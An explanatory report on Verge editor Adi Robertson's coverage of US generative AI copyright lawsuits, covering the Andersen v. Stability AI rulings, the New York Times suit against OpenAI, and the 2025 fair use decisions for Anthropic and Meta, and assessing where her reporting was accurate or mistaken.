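# Adi Robertson's reporting on generative AI copyright lawsuits and fair use

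## Who Adi Robertson is and what the lawsuits are about

Adi Robertson is senior editor for tech and policy at The Verge, a US technology news site. She regularly covers copyright law, including the many lawsuits filed in the 2020s over generative AI, software that produces text, images or music on request. Artists, authors, news publishers and record labels accuse the developers of copying their work without permission to build these systems. The developers' main defence is fair use, a rule of US copyright law that allows some unlicensed copying. Courts weigh four factors to decide whether it applies.

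The litigation is large and mostly unfinished. *Map of Copyright Ltgn v. AI cs in United States* (2026), a chart by the tracker ChatGPT Is Eating the World, apparently counts 139 suits in its title as of 31 August. The defendants include OpenAI, Meta, the music generator Suno and the carmaker Tesla, and in a few cases a technology company is the plaintiff. *AI and copyright* (2026), a July review by the law firm Clifford Chance, found no final US decision on liability, even from a trial court. Judges had ruled on fair use by then, but none had decided whether a developer is liable for training on material crawled from the web.

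### Robertson's coverage and her colleagues'

Robertson has worked at The Verge since 2011. Her author page, *Adi Robertson*, lists copyright law and online free expression among her subjects, along with virtual reality, DIY biohacking and the history of computing. Silicon Flatirons, a technology-law centre at the University of Colorado, has an older biography, also titled *Adi Robertson*, that describes her as a senior reporter on tech policy, law, speech and moderation, and games. It also credits her with designing web games, including You Have To Ban The President.

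AI copyright seems to be a small part of Robertson's output. Her archive at The Verge runs past eighty pages, and a single page can cover both South Korean privacy fines and a defamation trial. Two longer pieces matter most here. *Artists’ lawsuit against Stability AI and Midjourney gets more punch*, from August 2024, reports on a ruling in several artists' lawsuit against makers of image generators. Her June 2025 analysis, *Did AI companies win a fight with authors?*, covers the first two fair use rulings on generative AI, which went in favour of Anthropic and Meta. She also discussed those rulings as a guest on The Vergecast, the site's podcast, in the episode *What Meta and Anthropic really won in court*.

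The rest are quick posts, which run a few sentences in the site's news stream and often comment on another outlet's report. Three are in The Verge's *Copyright* stream. One relays a Wired reporter's account of a hearing in the New York Times's suit against OpenAI, which Robertson sums up as "everyone seems confused". Another highlights a 2023 Slack message from a Microsoft filing, in which a Times employee asks about an in-house equivalent of ChatGPT. The third points to a law professor's thread on deals between AI companies and publishers. These posts direct readers to other material more than they report, so her view of the law is found in the longer pieces and the podcast.

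Robertson's colleagues reported most of the main events. James Vincent wrote The Verge's first stories on two suits against Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. *AI art tools Stable Diffusion and Midjourney targeted with copyright lawsuit*, from January 2023, covers the suit by the artist Sarah Andersen and two others. *Getty Images sues AI art generator Stable Diffusion in the US* followed in February. In December 2023, Emma Roth covered the newspaper's suit in *The New York Times is suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement*. Jay Peters reported the Meta ruling in *Meta’s AI copyright win comes with a warning about fair use*. Hayden Field reported Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors in September 2025, in a story excerpted by the blogger Gruber (2025).

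Because Robertson is an editor, she may have shaped stories that carry someone else's name, but an outsider has only the bylines to go by. The Verge's masthead from late 2025 lists her first on the policy desk, where Field also works, while Peters and Roth are on the news side.

### The Verge's own stake

Vox Media owned The Verge throughout 2024 and 2025, when Robertson's main pieces on the subject appeared, and had business on both sides of the dispute.

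Vox Media signed a deal with OpenAI in May 2024. According to OpenAI's *A Content and Product Partnership with Vox Media* (2024), ChatGPT can draw on journalism from Vox Media's titles, including The Verge, with attribution and links back. OpenAI can also use the archives to improve its technology, and Vox Media can use OpenAI's tools in its shopping recommendations and advertising data platform. The companies did not disclose the price, according to MediaPost's *AI Rush*. Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024) pointed out that signing a deal may bring a publisher as much cash as suing and settling, and much sooner.

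Then in February 2025 Vox Media joined Condé Nast, Forbes Media, Politico and other publishers in suing Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, for copyright and trademark infringement. Richard Lawler told readers in a quick post in The Verge's copyright stream that the site's parent company was a plaintiff. The publishers listed 4,000 examples of what they called "verbatim regurgitations and substitutional summaries of news content". Regurgitation, in these cases, means output that repeats training material word for word or nearly so.

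The Verge discloses the OpenAI deal in the opening paragraph of the write-up of The Vergecast episode with Robertson. Her August 2024 article also names Vox Media among the publishers that took money for data access.

A reader can fairly conclude that The Verge's owner, Vox Media, had a financial interest in how courts ruled. If AI companies must pay for training material, a publisher's archive is worth more and Vox Media's suit against Cohere probably gets stronger. But Vox Media was also a partner of OpenAI and could be hurt by OpenAI's troubles, so its interests were mixed. There is little evidence that any of this influenced Robertson's coverage. The deal announcement quotes executives from the business side of the two companies and nobody from the newsroom. When Robertson mentions the deals, she notes that small AI firms have less money to buy data and individual artists have less leverage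 to demand payment, which does not promote the deals. Her post about the Slack message was also awkward for a publisher suing an AI company, as Vox Media soon would be. These few items can't rule out a subtler slant, for instance in the choice of stories.

In June 2026 Penske Media, which publishes Variety and Rolling Stone and was already Vox Media's largest shareholder, announced an agreement to buy The Verge. *Penske Acquires Remaining Vox Media Brands One Month After Murdoch* (Knapp, 2026) also reported the deal. The Vox Media name now belongs to a subsidiary of James Murdoch's Lupa Systems, which holds New York Magazine, Vox and the podcast network. Penske's announcement does not mention the OpenAI agreement, so it is unclear whether The Verge is still part of it.

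### Why training involves copying

A language model is a very large set of numbers used to predict what comes next in a text. Training sets those numbers. The developer gathers a huge collection of text, runs passages through the model, compares each prediction with the word that actually followed, and adjusts the numbers to make that word slightly more likely. Image models are trained differently, but they also need a collection of pictures.

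A developer makes a copy of a book when it downloads it for training, and usually makes more when it cleans the text and converts it into a form the model can process. US law gives the copyright owner the exclusive right to reproduce the work, so those copies need either permission or an exception such as fair use, even if nothing recognisable from the book remains in the finished model.

There was early confusion about how much of their training images the models retain. The artists' complaint against Stability AI described its image generator as a collage tool that held compressed copies of its training images. The Verge's report called this inaccurate, because the models hold mathematical representations of patterns across many images. Three weeks later, The Verge's story on Getty's complaint cited recent research that found Stable Diffusion had memorised some training images and could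 reproduce them almost exactly, though only in very few cases. The copyright lawyer Aaron Moss thought Getty had the better complaint because it focused on the "input stage ingestion of copyrighted images", a claim that does not depend on what the model retains.

So there are three legal questions in these cases, and press coverage often runs them together:

1. **Acquisition.** How did the developer get its copy? It might have bought the book, licensed it, scraped it from a website, or downloaded it from a shadow library, a site that distributes pirated books.
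2. **Training.** Is it lawful to use that copy to train a model without the owner's permission?
3. **Output.** Does the text or image that the model produces for a user infringe someone's copyright?

The answers can differ. A company could buy every book it uses and still sell a chatbot that reproduces chapters on request, or it could train on pirated files and release a model that never reproduces a line. According to Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs*, the judges in the Anthropic and Meta cases split on two new issues, one of which was whether piracy at the first step defeats a fair use defence at the second.

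Robertson distinguished between training and output when she explained those rulings. In a passage quoted in The Week's *Intellectual property*, she wrote that they "dealt specifically with training" and did not address how closely a model's output resembles the originals. She called that question "extremely pertinent", and it is central to the Times's case against OpenAI. Later events support her point. Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*, reports that in December 2025 a New York judge let claims about ChatGPT's output survive a motion to dismiss, which tests only whether a claim could succeed if the alleged facts were true. Even a scholarly defence of training, *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, holds that courts must judge outputs use by use and that regurgitated text may infringe.

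### The four factors, applied to a novel

Section 107 of the Copyright Act sets out the fair use factors. A judge weighs them together, with no fixed formula, and the defendant has to prove that the use was fair. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on the full text of a recently published detective novel and a great many other books, then sells the chatbot by subscription, and the novelist sues.

The first factor is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. The subscription counts against the company, but the company will argue that its use is transformative, meaning that it has a new purpose or character, because people buy the novel to read a story and the company used it to build software. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* argues more generally that the purpose of training is to research and create new AI. The novelist will answer that subscribers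 use the chatbot to write detective stories, among other things, which looks like the same purpose as the novel's. The country singer Tift Merritt similarly called the technology "not transformative at all" after hearing an AI imitation of her style. A lot depends on whether the judge considers only the training run or also what customers do with the product.

The second factor is the nature of the copyrighted work. Copyright protects imaginative writing more strongly than factual writing, so this factor favors a novelist more than the writer of a repair manual. It favors the novelist slightly less if the book is already published, as it is here. This factor seldom decides a case.

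The third factor is how much of the work was used, and the company used all of it. That would defeat many fair use defences, but courts also consider how much the purpose required and how much reached the public. In 2015 a federal appeals court accepted Google's scanning of entire books for a search engine, partly because users saw only snippets. The chatbot company would cite that precedent, but its case would be much weaker if the novelist could get the chatbot to reproduce whole chapters.

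The last factor is the effect on the market for the work or on its value. The novelist could allege three harms. The simplest is substitution, where people read the book through the chatbot instead of buying it. For that to happen, the chatbot would have to reproduce substantial parts of the book. In the Meta case, Peters reported, Judge Vince Chhabria found that the company's model could not reproduce enough of the authors' text to matter. The second harm is the lost fee for a training licence. Both judges in the 2025 rulings refused to count it, according to Fenwick. The usual objection is that counting it is circular, since the author is owed a fee only if the use is not fair.

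Market dilution is the most contested of the three. On this theory, AI output harms the novel by flooding its market with competing books, even if none of them copies a sentence. Chhabria took the theory seriously, reasoning in a passage quoted in Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now* (2025) that "books on the same topics or in the same genres" can take sales from the originals and so weaken the incentive to write. Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that favours wide access to authors' work, objects that this stretches copyright well past its traditional limits. A human writer who learned from the novel and then published ten rival mysteries would owe its author nothing, and they disagree over whether the law treats a machine differently when it does this at enormous scale.

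If a court accepts the theory, the novelist's own circumstances will matter. According to Reed Smith's summary of the Meta ruling, AI books are less likely to crowd out well-established authors. A famous crime writer with loyal readers might have a weaker claim than a beginner in a crowded genre, though the beginner would still need evidence of lost sales.

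## The first lawsuits, 2023 to early 2025

In January 2023 three artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, sued Stability AI. They also sued Midjourney and DeviantArt, an online art community, because both companies had built Stable Diffusion into their own image generators. Andersen, who draws the comic Sarah's Scribbles, had written an essay about typing her name into Stable Diffusion and getting new pictures in her style. JIPEL, a law journal at New York University, quotes her line "I see a monster forming" from the essay. In October Judge William Orrick, of the federal court in San Francisco, dismissed most of the artists' case against Stability AI. He was the first federal judge to rule on whether claims of this kind could go forward, according to *Artist's Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward*, by Ball, Lalla and colleagues.

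The one claim that survived was Andersen's, that Stability infringed her copyrights when it copied her pictures to train the model. McKernan and Ortiz could not bring the same claim because they had not registered their works, which US law requires before a copyright owner sues, as Crowell & Moring's *California Federal Court Trims Lawsuit Against Stability AI, Midjourney, and DeviantArt* (2023) explains.

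Most of the other copyright claims failed because the artists were vague about how the model worked. They alleged that Stable Diffusion contained "compressed copies" of its training images, which would make anyone who distributed it an infringer. Orrick asked whether they meant actual image files or instructions that could reconstruct a picture. The artists also alleged that every output was an unauthorised adaptation of the training images, but conceded that no output was likely to closely match any particular one. Orrick said an output must be substantially similar to a specific work to infringe it. He also dismissed a claim over the use of the artists' names because they had no example of the companies using those names in advertising.

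The judge let the artists amend their complaint. In November 2023 their lawyers filed a new version that added seven artists as plaintiffs and Runway AI, which had helped develop Stable Diffusion, as a defendant.

### The August 2024 ruling, claim by claim

Orrick ruled on the amended complaint on 12 August 2024, and Robertson's article came out the next day. Her account of the surviving claims matches the ruling, *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), but she misdescribes one of the dismissed claims and makes a bigger mistake about a different lawsuit.

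Stability did not challenge the training claim again. The first new claim Robertson reports is induced infringement, which means encouraging other people to infringe. The artists argued that Stability gave away models built from their work, so anyone who ran one would be copying that work. They quoted Stability's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, as saying the company compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them. Stability replied that "recreate" was one isolated word, and that people can use the model to make pictures that resemble nobody's work in particular. The Supreme Court had accepted a similar argument about video recorders in 1984. Orrick thought this case was different because the artists alleged that the model draws on copies of their work whenever it runs. He left for later the question of whether reproduction was a glitch, as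 Stability said, or the design. Robertson does not mention that Orrick also let an induced infringement claim against Runway go ahead.

Robertson covers the copyright claims against DeviantArt and Runway in one sentence. The claim against DeviantArt was a stretch, since the company had not trained anything. It offered DreamUp, a tool that ran Stable Diffusion, and argued that if this was infringement, so was the conduct of the millions of people who had downloaded the model. Orrick let the claim proceed because the artists now alleged in more detail that protected parts of their works remain inside the model. In response to Runway, he wrote that it did not matter at this stage that the works might exist there only as "algorithmic or mathematical representations".

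In *Artists Land a Win in Class Action Lawsuit Against A.I. Companies*, the artists' lawyers told Artnet News that the court had found their compressed-copies theory plausible. This was accurate, but plausibility is a low bar on a motion to dismiss. The ruling left open the factual question of whether The Verge had been right to reject the collage description.

Midjourney faced copyright claims and claims under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. Robertson focuses on the "Midjourney Style List", which named 4,700 artists whose styles users could ask for. Midjourney's chief executive, David Holz, had posted it on Discord, the chat platform where the product runs. Five of the plaintiffs said the list falsely implied their endorsement. Midjourney denied that it implied any endorsement and pointed to a message in which Holz said the names came from "wikipedia and magic the gathering".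 Orrick would not use that message to settle a disputed fact so early in the case. The artists also alleged that Midjourney had used their names in a public showcase of images, and Orrick thought the evidence would have to show whether a reasonable customer would be misled.

The article omits a second Lanham Act claim, probably the most ambitious one to survive. Copyright does not protect an artist's style, but the five artists argued that trademark law could, through trade dress, the distinctive look that tells customers who made a product. They described Andersen's trade dress as simple black-and-white cartoons, often of a young woman with dark hair, big eyes and a striped shirt. They alleged that CLIP, a component that connects words with images, lets Midjourney's users produce such a look by typing an artist's name. Orrick allowed the claim, though he acknowledged a treatise's statement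 that courts have "almost uniformly" refused to treat an artist's style as a trademark. If the artists won this claim, they could sue over imitations that copied no particular picture.

Robertson correctly reports that Orrick dismissed the claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. This law forbids removing copyright management information, such as a signature or watermark, to enable or conceal infringement. The artists said the training process strips it out. Robertson doesn't give Orrick's reason for the dismissal. He read the law as applying only to identical copies, and none of the artists had alleged an output identical to their own work. He acknowledged that the point was unsettled and that a court in Texas had disagreed, but he dismissed the claims for good.

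Robertson slightly misdescribes the claim over DeviantArt's terms of service, writing that the artists accused the site of breaching them "by allowing users' work to be scraped for AI training datasets". The artists admitted that DeviantArt played no part in the scraping, and Orrick found no allegation that the site had permitted it. The artists objected that DeviantArt adopted Stable Diffusion knowing that its members' art had been used to train the model. Orrick ruled that nothing in the terms prevented that. Robertson also omits a claim for unjust enrichment, which Orrick dismissed because it duplicated the copyright claims, though he gave the artists one last chance to rewrite it.

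The bigger mistake is in her survey of other cases, where she writes that some early suits had been thrown out, "including a GitHub Copilot case whose dismissal is mentioned in yesterday's ...". Programmers had brought that case in 2022 over an AI coding assistant from Microsoft-owned GitHub. Orrick cited it only for its ruling on copyright management information, and other claims were still pending. Her colleague Wes Davis had said so in a quick post in The Verge's copyright stream, apparently earlier that summer. Two years later the case was before a federal appeals court, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Robertson's article made plaintiffs appear to be doing worse than they were.

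### After the ruling

McKernan called the decision "a HUGE win" in a post on X that Robertson quotes. The artists could now demand information from the companies in discovery, when each side has to hand over evidence. Robertson added that this information would not necessarily become public, and that the surviving claims still had to be argued in court. Butterick, one of the artists' lawyers, wrote in *The end of the beginning* that the order did not mean they had won: "It only means we get to start". The case had mostly been on hold for more than 18 months.

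The case has moved slowly since then. By January 2026, the plaintiffs listed in the parties' *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026) no longer included McKernan or Hawke Southworth, an artist who joined in 2023. Orrick then granted most of Andersen's request for more time and moved the summary judgment hearing from 4 November 2026 to 17 February 2027, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies, gets pushed* (2026). Summary judgment is a ruling without trial when the evidence leaves no factual dispute that matters. Orrick will not decide whether training these image generators was fair use until more than four years after the artists sued.

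### Who had the most at stake

Robertson's article also describes the wider dispute. Plaintiffs say that AI companies' tools easily reproduce copyrighted works, and that the companies trained them illegally on huge numbers of those works. The companies reply that reproductions are rare and hard to produce, and that training is fair use. Robertson does not take a side and calls the outcome "difficult to predict".

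That was a reasonable judgement in August 2024. DeviantArt had asked Orrick to find fair use straight away, and he refused because the question needed evidence. The evidence on reproduction was also open to argument. Nicholas Carlini and others had tested Stable Diffusion on 350,000 of its training images and got 109 near-copies, about one in 3,200. Both sides cited the study. DeviantArt pointed out that the researchers had picked the images that appeared most often in the training data, so the rate for an ordinary picture is probably lower. The results support the companies' claim that reproductions are rare, but also help the artists argue that some works remain inside the model.

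Robertson then contrasted individual artists and small companies like Stability and Midjourney with OpenAI, Google and other large companies, which had signed multimillion-dollar data deals with publishers and photo providers. Because the small companies lack money and the artists lack leverage, she concluded, "for both sides of this dispute, the legal stakes are particularly high". She didn't spell out her reasoning, but it seems to be that a rich company can buy licences if it loses in court, and a large publisher can sell access to its archive even if the courts favour AI companies. A small developer that loses may have no affordable way to train its models, and an illustrator who loses may never be paid.

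This seems right about the artists, since no AI company needs one illustrator's pictures badly enough to negotiate for them. It is less clear for Midjourney, which had reported 20 million users that April, according to Artnet News, and might have been able to afford some licences. The artists also had leverage that Robertson does not discuss, because they had filed a class action on behalf of everyone in the United States who owned a copyright in a work used for training. The developers had alledgedly drawn on a dataset of five billion images, so a loss could cost them far more than one artist's fee. But Orrick has to approve the class first, which he will also consider at the February 2027 hearing, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment in UMG Recordings v. Suno pushed back to Jan. 8* (2026).

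### The New York Times against OpenAI and Microsoft

In December 2023, The New York Times (2023) sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to build competing products and had given its work particular emphasis in training. The newspaper claimed, in a passage that Emma Roth quoted in The Verge, that the companies' chatbots could recite its articles verbatim, summarise them closely and imitate their style. It said this cost it income from subscriptions, licensing, advertising and affiliate links, which pay a commission when readers buy a product.

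OpenAI replied in a blog post on 8 January 2024. It called regurgitation a "rare bug" that it was working to eliminate, and suggested that the Times had manipulated its prompts and picked the worst results from many attempts (Metz, 2024, *OpenAI accuses New York Times of 'not telling the full story'*). It also said the examples seemed to come from old articles that had spread across other websites (The Verge, *OpenAI claims The New York Times tricked ChatGPT into copying its articles*). OpenAI maintained that training on material from the internet is fair use. Ian Crosby, the Times's lead lawyer, answered that OpenAI had now conceded using the newspaper's work. That concession by itself did little to help the Times, because a company that relies on fair use is already arguing that its copying was allowed.

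In court, OpenAI alleged that the Times had paid someone to exploit the bug. The Times said it had only typed in the first few words or sentences of its articles, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). The examples are weak evidence of lost subscriptions, because few ordinary readers would use a chatbot that way, but they are better evidence that the model had memorised the articles.

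Robertson wrote about this case mainly in quick posts. On 24 December 2024 she covered Microsoft's attempt to get evidence of how Times reporters use chatbots, in The Verge's *The NYT was building an "internal ChatGPT equivalent" in 2023* (2024). Microsoft had attached a Slack conversation from 15 November 2023, about six weeks before the Times sued. Robertson read this as showing that the product team had "apparently" told developers to avoid other companies' language models because the Times was rolling out its own. She said it was unclear whether this became one of the tools the newspaper later announced.

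Robertson's post does not explain why Microsoft wanted the evidence. Microsoft presumably hoped to show that chatbots have uses other than replacing newspapers, even for the journalists suing over them. The Times called its staff's use of an internal chatbot irrelevant to whether the companies had trained illegally. The court was still working through this minor-looking dispute eight months after the post. *US judge explores relevance of newsroom chatbot to OpenAI, Microsoft defense* (Whitford, 2025) reports that in August 2025 a magistrate judge was looking into whether the chat logs could show legitimate, creative uses of protected material.

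Her next post on the case appeared in January 2025, on the day of the dismissal hearing. Its title quotes Kate Knibbs of Wired: "The OpenAI lawyer is back on Wirecutter not updating its chair recs." Wirecutter is the Times's product-review site, which earns money from affiliate links. Robertson called the suit "very expensive" and told readers to expect a decision "on whether to dismiss the case". That overstated what was at risk. As Axios' *NYT case against OpenAI and Microsoft can advance* (2025) pointed out, OpenAI and Microsoft had never asked the judge to dismiss the central claim, that they infringed copyright by copying articles for training, so it would have survived even if they had won every argument that day.

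OpenAI and Microsoft lost most of their arguments for dismissing the New York Times lawsuit. On 26 March 2025 Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss the claim that the two companies contributed to infringement by their users, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Copyright Claims Advance in OpenAI Lawsuit* (2025). He dismissed some other claims, including several under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. He gave his reasons in an opinion on 4 April. He also rejected OpenAI's argument that the Times was too late to sue over copying from more than three years before the complaint, IPWatchdog reported. The rulings did not settle fair use, and the judge would still have to consider whether chatbot answers substitute for reading the newspaper, according to OPB's *Judge allows New York Times copyright case against OpenAI to go forward* (2025).

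### Robertson's posts on the limits of copyright

Some of Robertson's other quick posts show her views on the lawsuits more clearly than her news reporting does. "Copyright jail isn't a thing", probably from August 2024, recommends a thread by Blake Reid, a technology law professor in Colorado, on the "complicated gamesmanship" behind deals between AI companies and publishers. The title is presumably a joke about how companies see the risk, since an infringer usually faces a bill and can often settle it with a deal. Reid concluded that copyright "just doesn't give a lot of people" affected by it "a seat at the table". Robertson made a similar point about artists and leverage around the same time, but Reid's criticism also covers people who own no valuable copyrights and would get nothing from a licensing deal.

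Robertson had pointed to a similar worry in a post from around August 2023 about AI guidance from Creative Commons, the organisation behind a widely used set of free copyright licences. She wrote that, "perhaps most importantly", the guidance treated copyright as only one concern alongside privacy, consent, bias and economic harm.

Around March 2025, Robertson recommended a newsletter by the writer Molly White, in a post titled "Content vampires". White worried less about AI giving people new ways to reach free knowledge than about AI companies draining Wikipedia and similar projects of the labour and money they depend on. A copyright suit would do little to prevent this, because Wikipedia's volunteers already let anyone reuse their text if they follow the licence. Robertson said White had "cogently" described problems with how both AI companies and open access creators approach copyright.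 The recommendation suggests, but doesn't prove, that Robertson doubted a win for copyright owners would help everyone whose work AI companies use.

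## The two fair use rulings of June 2025

On 23 June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic had made fair use of three authors' books when it trained its Claude models on them. Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, who sits in the same federal court in San Francisco, ruled for Meta against thirteen other authors. Before these rulings, no judge had decided whether training a large language model on copyrighted books is fair use. Both companies won on that question, but the judges disagreed about much of the law.

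Robertson's analysis came out within days. She called the rulings "qualified victories" that left the law less settled than before. The blog Digitpatrox carries the analysis without her byline, under the title *Meta and Anthropic cases make AI copyright even more complicated*. That version contains, almost word for word, the passage that The Week quoted under her name. Robertson also discussed the rulings in a Vergecast episode that The Verge released on 27 June.

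### Bartz v. Anthropic

Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes how Anthropic got books by the novelist Andrea Bartz and the nonfiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson. In 2021 and 2022 the company downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, most of them from Library Genesis. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had wanted to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog" of acquiring books lawfully. The company later became "not so gung ho" about training on pirated books, and in 2024 it started buying millions of print books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic kept the pirated and scanned files together in a permanent library, and its engineers picked out sets of books for training.

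Anthropic argued that all this copying had one purpose, to train models. Alsup instead applied the four fair use factors separately to the training copies, the scans and the pirated library.

Alsup called the training "exceedingly transformative". The authors had compared it to using their books to teach a person to write, and argued that they should be able to refuse. Alsup accepted the comparison but concluded that they could not refuse, because people may have to pay to get a book but do not pay again each time they remember it or draw on it in their own writing. He assumed that the models had memorised the books almost word for word. This did not help the authors, because Claude's filters kept such text from reaching users and the authors had not alleged any infringing output. He also thought it reasonable to copy whole books, since training a model takes billions of words.

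On market harm, Alsup assumed the authors were right that AI would produce a flood of competing works. He compared their complaint to one that "training schoolchildren to write well" would do the same, and said copyright law does not protect authors against competition. He also assumed that a market for training licences could develop, but held that the authors had no right to it. Only the second factor, the nature of the books, counted against Anthropic's training.

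Alsup ruled that the scans were fair use on the narrower ground that they changed the books' format, which saved space and made the books searchable. He saw the scans this way because Anthropic had bought the paper books and destroyed each one after scanning it, so it ended up with no extra copies, and there was no evidence that it shared the files with outsiders.

Anthropic lost on all four factors over the pirated library. Alsup would not treat the downloads as merely a step towards training, because Anthropic had kept books even after deciding never to train on them. Each download also replaced a copy that Anthropic could have bought. Alsup doubted that any company could justify pirating a book that was for sale, even if it immediately used the file for a fair purpose and then deleted it, but he did not base his decision on that view. He ordered a trial on the pirated library and the resulting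 damages.

### Kadrey v. Meta

The plaintiffs against Meta included the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz. Meta first tried to license books, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But publishers generally did not hold the rights to license books for AI training, and only one named a price. After the matter reached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta trained its Llama models on files from Library Genesis instead, according to Chhabria's ruling, the *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025).

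Chhabria agreed that the training was highly transformative, but he gave more weight than Alsup to the fourth factor and considered three ways Meta might have harmed the market for the authors' books.

The authors argued that Llama could reproduce their text. Meta's expert used prompts designed to make the models do this and never got more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the plaintiffs' books. The authors' expert got 50 words and marks from the model most prone to reproducing text in 60% of tests. Chhabria pointed out that Google had won its book-scanning case even though its users could see scattered snippets totaling as much as 16% of a book.

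The authors suing Meta argued mainly that the company had deprived them of licence fees for training. Chhabria rejected this argument on the usual ground that counting such fees is circular.

The argument Chhabria found promising was market dilution, the harm from a flood of competing AI works, and he developed most of it himself. The Supreme Court has said that the only market harm that matters is substitution. Chhabria replied that "indirect substitution is still substitution," as when a reader buys a machine-written romance novel instead of a human-written one. In his view, earlier courts had little reason to worry about this because a single similar work does little damage, whereas a model can generate millions.

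He also said a court should compare Meta's conduct with a world where companies train models without copyrighted books. Those models could presumably still write some competing books, though less well. The harm would vary with the kind of work as well as the author's fame. He expected more harm to news articles and gardening guides than to memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them.

The thirteen authors offered almost nothing to support this theory. They did not mention dilution in their complaint or in their own motion. One of their experts cited reports of AI-generated books flooding Amazon, but the authors did not show that Llama could write such books, that these competed with their own, how many sales they would lose, or how much difference training on copyrighted books made. Meta's expert found no discernible effect on the authors' sales after Llama 3 came out. Meta had the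 burden of proving fair use, but it was the only side with evidence on the point, so Chhabria ruled in its favour. He added that the question would have gone to trial if the authors had offered any evidence a jury could rely on.

Meta did not win the whole case, because the authors' claim that it had distributed their books by torrenting was still pending. Meta had obtained the books through this form of file sharing, in which people who download a file often upload parts of it to others. Chhabria rejected the authors' claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in a separate ruling, *Order Granting Meta's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California), because he had already found the copying to be fair use.

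### Where the judges contradict each other

Chhabria criticised Alsup's order by name. He wrote that teaching children to write is "not remotely like" building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works. He called Alsup's comparison an "inapt analogy" and no excuse for "blowing off the most important factor".

Chhabria's point about scale is a good answer to Alsup's analogy, but it doesn't settle the legal dispute, because Alsup had already assumed that there would be a flood of competing books. He thought copyright law doesn't cover competition from books that contain no copied material, however many there are. Chhabria thinks the number matters a great deal. Better evidence of market dilution could therefore win a case before Chhabria but would not help before Alsup. Neither judge can bind the other, so an appeals court will have to resolve the conflict.

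They also disagreed about piracy. Chhabria held that a court must judge a download by its ultimate purpose, and he cited Alsup's order as a contrary ruling. Since Meta downloaded the books to train Llama, he considered the downloads transformative too. The judges disagreed partly because the facts differed. Anthropic had kept a general library indefinitely, while the evidence indicated that Meta's downloads all served training. But the judges would probably disagree even on identical facts. Alsup counted every pirated copy as a lost sale, while Chhabria said that the "loss of isolated sales to AI developers" could not change the outcome. A company that pirated a novel, trained on it and deleted it would have a good chance of winning on this point before Chhabria but very little chance before Alsup.

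Alsup likened a model to a reader who wants to become a writer, but Chhabria wrote that a model predicts missing words billions or trillions of times, which "is not how a human reads a book". This disagreement had no effect on the results, and both judges found the training transformative.

### Robertson's claims against the opinions

Robertson was right to call the victories qualified. Anthropic still faced a trial. Meta's win applied only to the thirteen plaintiffs, and Chhabria said it meant that they had "made the wrong arguments", not that Meta's training was lawful. Robertson was wrong to say that he "dismissed" their complaint, since he granted summary judgment on part of the case and left the distribution claim pending.

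She makes a more important mistake about Alsup. She writes that he "wasn't faced with the kind of argument Chhabria suggested" and seemed "potentially unsympathetic" to it, but the authors had made a general version of the argument, which he rejected as a matter of law. The Verge's summary of the podcast has a similar problem. It describes the judges in both cases as "desperate for someone to come in and do better", which fits Chhabria, but Alsup only said that the authors could sue again if Claude started giving users infringing text.

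Robertson's warning that piracy left Anthropic open to "massive financial damage" was sound. US law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, as May notes in *What does the biggest AI copyright payout in history actually change*. At that rate, damages for half a million books, roughly the number in Anthropic's later settlement, would come to $75 billion. A jury could have awarded far less, and Robertson leaves out Alsup's statement that Anthropic's later purchases might affect the amount.

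Robertson is less accurate about why Anthropic was exposed to liability. She writes that for Alsup, training on lawfully acquired material is fair use but "training on pirated material is a different story". Alsup found the training fair even though Anthropic had trained on some of the pirated books. He faulted the company for downloading them and keeping them in its library. Goodwin's *District Court Issues AI Fair Use Decision* (2025), a law firm's summary, makes this distinction correctly. The distinction matters because Anthropic might owe a great deal for the books even if training Claude on them didn't infringe copyright.

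She then says other companies face the same danger, since nearly every big developer had used pirated material or was suspected of it. She quotes Blake Reid, the law professor whose thread she had recommended in 2024, who says that evidence of an engineer torrenting with executives' approval "turns the company into a money piñata". But she doesn't mention that Chhabria disagreed with Alsup on this point. Meta had torrented books after the matter went to Zuckerberg, and Chhabria had just ruled in its favor on the downloads, so the risk, though real, depended heavily on the judge.

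Robertson also wrote that, on Chhabria's reasoning, "the entire field of AI system training" might be incompatible with fair use. Chhabria did predict that training without permission would be illegal "in many circumstances". ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) classes such predictions as dicta, which are remarks not needed to decide the case and therefore not binding. "The entire field" is too broad because Chhabria allowed for exceptions, such as nonprofit training for medical research and works that AI is unlikely to compete with. It is only a slight exaggeration for commercial chatbots trained on books, where he found it "hard to imagine" that fair use would apply if the harm to the market was significant.

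Robertson's last major claim is that neither ruling reached the question of output. This is correct if it means that neither judge decided when a chatbot's answer infringes copyright. But output affected both decisions. Alsup said that infringing output would have made this "a different case", and Chhabria relied on tests of what Llama could reproduce. Robertson reports both points. She was also right that the rulings offered little guidance on products that do reproduce protected material. One of her examples was Disney's suit over its characters appearing in Midjourney's output.

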